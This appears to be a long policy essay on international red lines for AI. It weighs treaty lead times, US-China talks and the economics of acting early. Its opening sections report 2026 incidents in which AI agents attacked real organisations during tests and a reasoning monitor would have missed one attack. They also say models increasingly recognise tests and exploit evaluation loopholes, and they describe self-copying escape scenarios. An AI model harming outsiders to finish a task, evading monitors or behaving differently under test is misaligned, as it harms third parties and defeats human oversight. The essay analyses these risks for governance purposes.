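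People disagree about how much of this to blame on the models. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of rogue agents helps companies avoid responsibility for how they designed and managed the tests. That is a fair point about liability, but the models' behaviour still matters, because companies will make other mistakes and the consequences will depend partly on what the models do.

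The incidents met all four conditions for some harm, though not for anything near a catastrophe. The models were capable, they would harm outsiders to finish a task, a setup error or a deliberate choice gave them access, and the defences failed. The conditions were also connected, because the error that led to the Mythos 5 attack, treating the environment as simulated, would also have defeated one of the defences. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the attack, because that reasoning led the monitor to the same error. However, Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

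### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. These admissions weaken their second premise considerably, since Anthropic's four incidents happened in the kind of tests it runs before releasing a model.

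They still think the best remedy is AI control, which means restricting and monitoring agents regardless of how the agents are disposed to behave. They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling more capable agents will require better ones. They also think that AI might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible, and that this justifies urgent action. Two leading critics of AI alarm therefore now accept much of the case for urgent action, at least on cyber risk, but they want liability, organisational standards and better defences rather than a general prohibition.

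Their wider view has changed less. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that such a discontinuity is close. They asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society.

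In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions about the limits of AI. They predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI models have since roughly matched superforecasters on one benchmark, so the first prediction still holds, but only narrowly. If the second proved wrong, that would matter more for red lines, because mass manipulation would become a much more serious danger.

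### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low as of 15 July. METR's best guess was that this was correct. But in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

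The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

The reason a risk is rated low matters as much as the rating. Suppose two companies' models each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The first company's models have only a 0.2% chance of being capable of it, but if they were, disposition, access and weak defences would lead to one half the time. The second company's models are certainly capable, but the other factors keep the chance at 0.1%. If the first company's models became fully capable and nothing else changed, its risk would rise from 0.1% to 50%, while the second company's would stay at 0.1%.

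METR's finding puts Anthropic nearer the first company, though nobody knows the real numbers. It supports calm about the models of July 2026, because a system that can't carry out a catastrophe won't cause one, however badly its developer supervises it. Later models are more worrying, because the risk is being kept low by limited capability, which Anthropic and its competitors are working to increase. The safeguards have to improve before the capability arrives, and METR's findings give little assurance that they will.

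It is also hard to tell how close current models are to dangerous capabilities. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that capabilities and dispositions "might change suddenly with scale". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

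Anthropic's own rating of sabotage risk has risen a little. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated the risk from the summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible".

Models could become less willing to cause harm as they become more capable, which would offset some of the danger. In Anthropic's replica of the test that went wrong, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about the reason. Better training may have made the newer models safer, or they may have become better at recognising a test, which would not make them safer outside it.

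### From small incidents to large ones

Kapoor and Narayanan take the 2026 incidents as support for their "continuity hypothesis". The agents misbehaved publicly while they were still bad at hiding what they did and far from causing serious harm, so companies and governments had a chance to react. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* likewise finds no evidence for a sharp "before" and "after", because AI's capabilities have so far grown continuously, though exponentially.

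However, damage can grow suddenly even when capability grows smoothly. An AI system that tries to copy itself onto outside computers may fail many times, causing only a small incident each time. A slightly better system might succeed, and if people cannot find all the copies, the damage could be far greater than in any earlier incident.

Small incidents can prove that a dangerous combination is possible. Before 2026, it was reasonable to doubt that a leading company's model would attack real organisations during a routine test, but that doubt is no longer reasonable. Small incidents also expose particular weaknesses. For example, Anthropic had not tested its models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

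These incidents are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Seven of Anthropic's runs and nine of the institute's affected real outsiders, and none was catastrophic. Even if all sixteen were independent and typical of future runs, that record would not rule out, at the usual 95% level of confidence, a chance of about 17% that the next such run would be catastrophic. Nobody believes the chance is that high for current models, but they base that belief on what they know about the models' limits, not on the number of incidents. In all sixteen runs, the model also had a hacking exercise to complete and ran without the cyber safeguards of released models, so such incidents should be much rarer in ordinary use.

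The count of incidents also depends on how thoroughly companies search. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, which happened in January and came to light only in August. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. That is reassuring about those models, but one of them broke into real systems seven months before its developer knew, and a more capable model could do a great deal of harm in that time.

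## How long a prohibition takes, and whether acting later is harder

A prohibition prevents the most harm if governments have it in place before the dangerous capability arrives. The third premise of the argument for urgency is that agreements take a long time to make, and the fourth is that waiting makes them harder to reach. History supports the third premise well, but the fourth holds much better for some red lines than for others.

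### The stages of lead time

Governments first have to agree on a treaty text, and enough of them must then ratify it for it to enter into force. Members usually also have to pass national laws, because a treaty binds states, and many of those who could do what it prohibits are companies or individuals. Finally, somebody needs a way to check that members comply.

National laws can lag far behind the treaties they implement. The United States joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 but did not make it a federal crime for private individuals to develop such weapons until 1990. Congress passed the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention eighteen months after the treaty took effect. Such delays would do more damage with AI, because companies build the most capable systems.

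Legislating without a treaty isn't quick either. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its prohibitions first applied in February 2025, three years and ten months later.

### Six treaties

The table measures six treaties from the first formal step that governments took towards the rule.

| Treaty | First formal step | Signed or adopted | In force | Time to agree | Total time | Checks on compliance |
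|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (nuclear weapons) | December 1961, UN resolution | July 1968 | March 1970 | 6 years 7 months | 8 years 3 months | Inspections of nuclear sites |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968, British proposal | April 1972 | March 1975 | 3 years 8 months | 6 years 7 months | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980, working group in Geneva | January 1993 | April 1997 | 12 years 10 months | 17 years 1 month | Inspections, some at short notice |
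| Montreal Protocol (ozone-destroying chemicals) | January 1982, first UN talks | September 1987 | January 1989 | 5 years 8 months | 7 years | National reports and measurements of the air |
| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1996, Canadian invitation | December 1997 | March 1999 | 1 year 2 months | 2 years 5 months | National reports |
| Protocol on blinding lasers | October 1986, Swedish and Swiss initiative | October 1995 | July 1998 | 9 years | 11 years 9 months | None |

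Half of the treaties took more than seven and a half years. The Global Call's signatories allowed fifteen months for red lines to be both agreed and operating, and the fastest treaty took almost twice that long.

These figures depend on when the count begins. Negotiators wrote the Montreal Protocol in nine months, but only after years of preparatory talks. The Mine Ban Treaty would take six years and five months if the count began with the campaign's launch in October 1992. The six examples also include only treaties that governments finished, which makes diplomacy look faster than it is.

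Inspections account for much of the difference. The chemical weapons negotiators had to settle how foreign inspectors would enter military sites and private factories, and the Soviet Union did not accept mandatory inspections at short notice until 1987. Britain had proposed dealing with biological weapons separately because chemical weapons were going to take so long. President Nixon then renounced the American biological programme in 1969, so the United States had little to give up by signing a ban, and the finished treaty had no inspectors. Talks on nuclear tests were also stalled for years over inspections, until American, British and Soviet negotiators left underground tests out of their 1963 treaty and finished it in under two weeks.

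Negotiators of other treaties had to wait for the most reluctant countries to agree. Talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty stalled while the United States and the Soviet Union argued over how far NATO allies, especially West Germany, could share control of nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons then wanted help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament in return for joining. Canada avoided this kind of delay on landmines by inviting countries to sign a complete ban and going ahead without those that refused.

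Industry mattered most for the Montreal Protocol. A few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

The ban on blinding lasers is the closest precedent for prohibiting a technology before its wide use. Armies had hardly begun to deploy these weapons, and the protocol covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, not rangefinders or other useful military lasers. The ban still took almost twelve years, so starting early doesn't ensure a quick result.

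### Whether the treaties held

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of leaving out inspections to reach agreement faster. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for looking after the treaty, but while joining, it built up a vast secret weapons programme, much of it under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

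The United States suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. Under the treaty, it could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, seventeen years after the treaty entered into force.

A data centre running prohibited AI research would look much like one running permitted research, just as a biological weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine plant. Governments could probably agree quickly on a ban on self-improving AI with no means of verification, but each would then have to guess whether its rivals were obeying.

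Inspections have not prevented every breach. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by July 2023, yet investigators found that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. One of them, North Korea, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003.

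The Montreal Protocol has the best record. Members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. When emissions of one banned chemical rose after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China using air measurements, and the emissions then fell.

The Mine Ban Treaty and the protocol on blinding lasers also lack inspectors. Blinding lasers were easier to give up than mines because few generals wanted the lasers, while they relied on mines. All five permanent members of the Security Council joined the laser protocol, and no army has used such weapons widely. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia.

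### Autonomous weapons as a test of deadlines

Governments have been negotiating for much longer about lethal autonomous weapons than about any other proposed AI red line. These weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the protocol on blinding lasers. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

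In September 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated a call for a ban, "with a view to concluding a legally binding instrument by next year" (Mishra, *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*). Government experts were then working under a 2023 mandate to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). They were due to finish in 2026, but by producing those elements rather than a treaty.

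In October 2026 seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). His timetable was a year longer but added only five days of talks. Much of a treaty's lead time is the wait between meetings, which governments could easily shorten if they wanted to.

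When the members met in November, a clear majority supported starting treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker over the last two days. The proposed treaty became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still included a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

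Experts will draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument, but it falls far short of the binding ban that Guterres wanted by the end of 2026.

Russia was the most determined opponent. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to EU diplomats cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. A majority vote would have produced a treaty sooner, though probably without many of the countries that build such weapons.

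### What happens when a deadline passes

In Geneva, the approaching deadline put the most pressure on the countries that wanted a treaty. According to Stanciuc, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Running out of time did not hurt Russia, which was content to have no treaty.

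The effort to ban landmines had met the same obstacle in the same convention. In May 1996 its members agreed to limit mines but not to ban them. Five months later Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised diplomats in Ottawa by inviting them back to sign a ban by December 1997, and 122 governments did so. Supporters met the deadline because they could finish the treaty without their opponents.

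A treaty can be adopted on schedule and still not take effect. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty called for a treaty banning nuclear tests to be completed by 1996, and the UN General Assembly adopted one in September 1996. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because all 44 countries named in the treaty must ratify it first.

Missing a deadline does much less damage once a treaty is operating. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention were supposed to destroy their stocks by 2007. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, but inspectors tracked the remaining stocks throughout and the obligation never lapsed.

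The Global Call's deadline resembles Guterres's more than Axworthy's, since the organisers couldn't adopt anything themselves and no group of states had promised to proceed without the objectors. Missing the date doesn't have to end the effort, as officials have already named new dates in 2027. But if supporters keep replacing the date, opponents will learn that they only have to wait.

### Ways in which waiting could make agreement harder

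Guterres told the Security Council in 2025 that the window for shaping AI was closing. Four developments could end that opportunity, and they affect different red lines.

The spread of model weights is the most serious obstacle to acting later, because governments cannot recall weights that a developer has published. Companies also develop commercial interests in free models. In July 2026 a bitter dispute broke out in the American AI industry over Kimi K3 and other Chinese models with downloadable weights, as Capelouto (2026) reported in *Token diplomacy*. However, only a few developers have each more capable generation of models at first. Governments that delay lose control over the abilities that have already spread, but they can still restrict the release of later models.

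A ban becomes more disruptive as the economy grows more dependent on AI. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, that AI is still a small part of the world economy. They also find that many developing countries already prioritize access to AI over regulating it. If AI becomes essential to hospitals and banks, switching off a prohibited model will be harder than it is today.

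The chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol were used in refrigerators and air conditioners around the world, but countries still gave them up because manufacturers could offer substitutes. Dependence on AI should likewise be no great obstacle to a red line if developers can supply a model that does the same work without the prohibited behaviour. It would be a serious obstacle if the model needed the same ability for both the useful work and the prohibited behaviour, as may be the case with automated AI research.

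Military use of autonomous weapons is already becoming entrenched. In 2025 Pakistan's defence minister told the Security Council that the conflict with India that May was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another (Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, 2025). Such weapons were not yet widely deployed by November 2026 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The different outcomes of the laser and landmine bans suggest that this is a good time to act. They are only two cases, though, and blinding lasers were never as useful to armies as drones are now.

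Racing between companies and between countries is the weakest support for the claim that acting later is harder. It makes agreement difficult today, but it will make later agreement harder only if it intensifies. Rivals can also tire of a race or become frightened by it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles in 1972, after building them for more than a decade.

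### The case that later could be easier

Wilkinson and colleagues argue almost the opposite of the fourth premise. They think binding agreement on AI is nearly impossible now and expect rapid progress only after a crisis, when inaction becomes too damaging for governments to defend.

Chernobyl, one of their examples, shows how fast diplomacy can move. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents. It entered into force in October, six months after the explosion, which is a shorter lead time than for any treaty in the table. However, the convention only required states to share information, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had already written guidelines for that. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.

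The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to tougher capital rules for banks and a new international board to watch for instability. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this partly to the crisis hitting every major economy at once, and partly to the institutions that already existed. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 hit more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, but it led to little new international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan ready.

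The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 fit this pattern. They were alarming but did limited damage, and governments responded with statements and incident reporting rather than prohibitions. A worse incident might prompt stronger action. But it might also be blamed on one country's company and leave other countries unharmed, which would give rival governments less reason to act together than bank regulators had in 2008.

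Waiting for a crisis before acting is reasonable only if the world can recover from the first one, so it is a poor plan for an engineered pandemic or for AI that has spread beyond anyone's control. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to write "off-the-shelf" treaties now, with red lines already in them, because the chance to use them after a crisis will be short. Chatham House suggests that drafters leave difficult questions such as enforcement until the text is up for approval. That would save time on the easy parts, but inspections took longest to settle in the chemical weapons negotiations, and a crisis would leave little time to negotiate them. Drafters should try to settle at least some of the difficult questions beforehand.

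Better evidence is another reason to wait. Negotiators who know how a model escapes its test environment can write a more exact rule than those who are guessing. But governments can also start early and tighten the rules as evidence improves, as they did with the ozone agreements. In 1985 they signed a framework convention with no controls on ozone-depleting chemicals. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required members to halve their use of the main ones, and in 1990, as the science grew clearer, members agreed to phase those out completely. They could tighten the rule quickly because the treaty and its regular meetings already existed.

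Verification can improve in the same way. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme while under inspection, and in 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced wider powers of access. But such improvement isn't guaranteed. Negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection system for biological weapons, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

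### What Washington and Beijing have said

No agreement on frontier AI can achieve much without the United States and China. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States "totally reject[s] all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" and global governance, Klare reports. That position rules out a UN regulator but leaves room for deals between governments, and Donald Trump has since made several with Xi Jinping.

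Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first American president to do so in nine years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the visit as a step towards dealing with AI more pragmatically. In Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

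They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition, and that the US had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The day after the meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

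That same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. The two positions are consistent if Washington accepts the principle but doesn't want it to be legally binding. The principle is also so loose that a general who approves a list of targets in the morning counts as involved in the attacks that drones choose to make in the afternoon.

China is friendlier to international institutions than the United States is. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and a year later it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, as Asia Times reports. But Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Washington objects to a central authority, and the treaty that the Global Call's organisers want would need both a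 central authority and intrusive inspections.

Shared testing might avoid the worst of this. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* proposes that the United States certify the safety of all models, including Chinese ones with downloadable weights, and require hosting sites to demand a certificate. China could set up a similar system or use the American one. Testers can examine a finished model without learning how its developer trained it, so this would require less of China than inspections would. But it would not cover models that companies keep for their own research, which is where recursive self-improvement would begin.

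### Which agreements fit the time available

Governments can choose among forms of agreement with very different lead times. The ranges below come from the precedents and are rough.

| Form | Lead time | Main weakness | Red lines it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Weeks to months | Nobody has to obey it | A first statement of which conduct is unacceptable |
| Deal between two governments | Under a year for a simple promise, six years or more with inspections | Either side can leave, and other countries are free to ignore it | Keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions |
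| Coalition rule | Two to four years | Countries outside the coalition can carry on | AI that poses as human, mass surveillance, conditions for selling a model |
| Global treaty with inspections | Eight to seventeen years | It may come too late | Limits on development that rivals won't accept on trust |

The estimates for two governments are based on American and Soviet experience. The hotline between Washington and Moscow began working in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Talks on medium-range nuclear missiles opened in November 1981, and the resulting treaty, which had thorough inspections, entered into force in June 1988.

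Large meetings are better at producing declarations than detailed rules. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that India's summit would produce no meaningful agreement on governance because it was too crowded. A coalition can work faster, but it has less power over AI than it had over landmines. A country that gives up mines at least clears its own land, whereas an AI coalition without the United States or China would leave most frontier developers unrestricted. It could exert pressure mainly by limiting access to its markets, which would affect products on sale but hardly affect research inside a company.

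Limits on AI self-improvement are the hardest to put in place in time. They need the inspections that take longest to negotiate. Of the treaties in the table, none that used inspectors took effect within eight years of its first formal step, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The only binding rules likely to arrive in time are national laws in the few countries with leading developers, together with a deal between Washington and Beijing that starts with promises and adds checks later. A global treaty could follow, but work on its inspection rules would have to start well before countries were ready to sign it.

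## Deciding when the date is unknown

The last premise of the argument for urgency is that the loss early action averts outweighs its drawbacks. Governments have to judge this without knowing when a capability will arrive. They can still compare starting now with starting later, because a delay matters only if the capability arrives within a particular period.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a prohibition takes L years to put in place, and governments are considering waiting d years before they begin. It takes effect in year L if they begin now, and in year L + d if they wait. The delay matters only if a capability arrives between those years, because before year L the prohibition is not in force under either plan, and after year L + d it is in force under both.

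Let F(t) be the chance that the capability arrives within t years, D the loss it would cause on arrival, and e the share of that loss that the rule would avert. On average, starting now instead of d years later gains:

[F(L + d) − F(L)] × e × D

Take a lead time of three years, a delay of two, a loss of 1,000 (in billions of dollars, say) and a rule that averts 10% of it. Two invented forecasters, Priya and Oskar, get these results:

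| | Chance of arrival within 3 years | Chance of arrival within 5 years | Gain from starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 20% | 35% | 15% × 10% × 1,000 = 15 |
| Oskar | 85% | 92% | 7% × 10% × 1,000 = 7 |

Oskar is far more worried about the near future, yet gains less than half as much from starting early, because the capability will probably arrive before the rule does. This gives Oskar a reason to want something quicker than a treaty. Suppose an emergency national law takes one year to pass, and Oskar sees a 35% chance that the capability arrives within that year. Starting on the law now instead of in two years gains (85% − 35%) × 10% × 1,000, or 50. Even if a hasty law averted only 4% of the loss, the gain would be 20, almost three times what Oskar gets from starting the slower rule early.

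A government that knows only the median date can't tell whether a two-year delay is dangerous. It needs the probability that the capability will arrive by each of the two dates when the rule might take effect. Suppose Priya and Jun both put the median eight years away, but Jun is confident that the capability won't come much sooner, and gives it a 1% chance within three years and 3% within five. Jun's gain from an early start is then 2, against Priya's 15.

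### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the harm as a single event that happens as soon as the capability arrives. If harm usually follows a capability by a few years, F should instead be the chance that the harm has happened, which makes every date later.

It also assumes that the lead time is the same whenever governments start. If waiting makes agreement harder and the lead time grows from three years to four, the delayed rule takes effect in year six. With a 40% chance of arrival by then, Priya's gain from starting now rises from 15 to 20. But if a crisis during the two-year wait cuts the lead time to one year, the delayed rule also takes effect in year three, and starting now gains nothing. The dispute over whether acting later is harder is therefore largely about how the lead time changes over time.

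Many harms from AI recur. Suppose the capability does 100 units of damage every year once it arrives, and a rule prevents 10% of that while in effect. The expected gain from starting now is the 10 units prevented each year, multiplied by the extra years of protection and by the average chance that the capability exists during those years. If the probabilities rise evenly, that average is 27.5% for Priya and 88.5% for Oskar, so the expected gain over two years is 5.5 units by Priya's estimates and 17.7 by Oskar's.

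This reverses the earlier ranking. Expecting AI to be dangerous soon weakens the case for a slow treaty against a single sudden catastrophe, but strengthens the case for a slow treaty against fraud, surveillance or cyberattacks that continue year after year. For a capability that already exists, such as making sexual deepfakes, the gain is 20, the highest possible with these figures.

### What an early rule costs

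Priya should favour starting early if having the rule two years sooner costs less than 15. Some of that cost is easy to overlook.

The most obvious drawback of a limit is the loss of benefits. A limit on automated research, for example, could delay new medicines. Even the prospect of a rule can discourage useful work. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible.

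An early rule may also target the wrong danger. In 2025 forecasters greatly overestimated how much chatbots would help novices in the laboratory, and British officials did not expect AI to take over their hardest test network until 2027. Negotiators who relied on these expectations could have spent years on the less urgent danger.

A rule can also give some companies a reason to defend it after it has stopped being useful. If the rule requires an expensive proof of safety, a large company can afford the lawyers and testers, but a small competitor may not be able to. This is a greater problem for licensing than for a narrow prohibition, which requires little of developers who are far from violating it.

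Finally, a false alarm could weaken the rule. Priya thinks there is a 65% chance that the capability will not arrive within five years. Suppose that governments then lose faith in the warnings and enforce the rule less strictly, so that it averts 8% of the loss instead of 10% when the capability does arrive. The expected harm is 65% × 2% × 1,000, or 13, which nearly cancels the gain of 15. Campaigners can reduce this harm by stating probabilities, since five years without the capability would not refute a 35% chance, but the public may not remember the number.

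### The value of waiting to learn

Delay can also help if governments learn something in the meantime. Economists call this quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible decision. The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and from work Claude Henry published the same year.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest of unknown value that people could clear for farming. If the forest turns out to contain very useful genetic information, preserving it is worth 320, and preserving it for now but clearing it later is worth 140. If it doesn't, preserving it is worth only 60, and clearing it later is still worth 140. An owner who waits to find out can preserve the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one. At even odds, that is worth 230 on average, compared with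 190 for committing today to preserve the forest for ever. Clearing the forest today would rule out ever getting the 320.

Waiting has this value only if people learn something in the meantime. If nobody will know more in two years than they do now, waiting only delays the decision by two years.

People can argue for waiting to regulate AI because a bad rule may be hard to undo, or for acting now because the damage from AI may be hard to undo too. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, explains that these two kinds of irreversibility "work in opposite directions" and gives an example in which they are almost evenly balanced.

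A government can pay $2 billion, which it will never get back, to end a form of pollution. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favours paying now by $0.5 billion. But in ten years the government will know whether the pollution is more or less harmful than expected, and waiting to find out is worth $0.087 billion more than acting now. If the pollution disappears at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is worth $0.162 billion more than waiting.

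Pindyck also found that more uncertainty can favour waiting. When the possible damage ranged from $0 to $40 per ton instead of $10 to $30, with the same average, the advantage of waiting grew from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion. Waiting makes it possible to avoid a policy that proves unnecessary, which saves more when the mild outcome is milder. However, Pindyck's pollution builds up slowly, so a government that waits ten years can still prevent most of the later damage. It could not do so if a pathogen had already spread or an AI system had copied itself beyond anyone's reach.

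Whether to set a red line early depends largely on which of the two mistakes governments could correct. They can repeal a law or amend a treaty, though often slowly, but they cannot recall model weights once a developer has published them. That favours early limits on publishing the weights of dangerous models. But governments should be slower to adopt a detailed technical rule that steers the whole industry towards one design. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where military priorities influenced the early choice of reactors and made it harder to develop others that might have been safer.

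Starting work on a prohibition also doesn't commit governments to adopting it. If they begin now and the work takes three years, they can use that time to learn, and they can still change the draft or abandon it. Quasi-option value is therefore a good argument for waiting to ratify a detailed ban, but a poor one for delaying negotiations. Governments find it hard to abandon a text after years of work, though, so the freedom to stop is worth less than it seems.

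### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive.

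Collingridge's dilemma gives governments a reason to prefer rules they can easily revise, though it doesn't determine when they should act. It also gives them a reason to look for ways to learn about the technology's effects sooner or keep the technology changeable for longer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". AI improves rapidly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious harm. The experts do not say which mistake is worse because their mandate excludes policy recommendations.

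They report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before a model's release. This weakens the case for waiting, because waiting helps only if more evidence arrives, and tests that models can recognise provide less of it.

### Two economic models of when to adopt AI

Economists have modelled how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. Their answers depend heavily on how people find out about the danger.

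*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which it does lasting damage in the sectors that use it. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, and some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will happen.

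A sector should switch when:

extra output per year > μ × λ × η × the lasting loss from being stuck with the new technology

Here μ is the current estimate of the probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the chance that it strikes in any one year if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector will be unable to switch back. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so a sector that switches at once faces a 0.5% chance per year of a disaster after which it can't switch back. This risk is small, but the loss could last forever, and the new technology is initially no better than the old. If no disaster occurs for 20 years, μ falls to about 8%.

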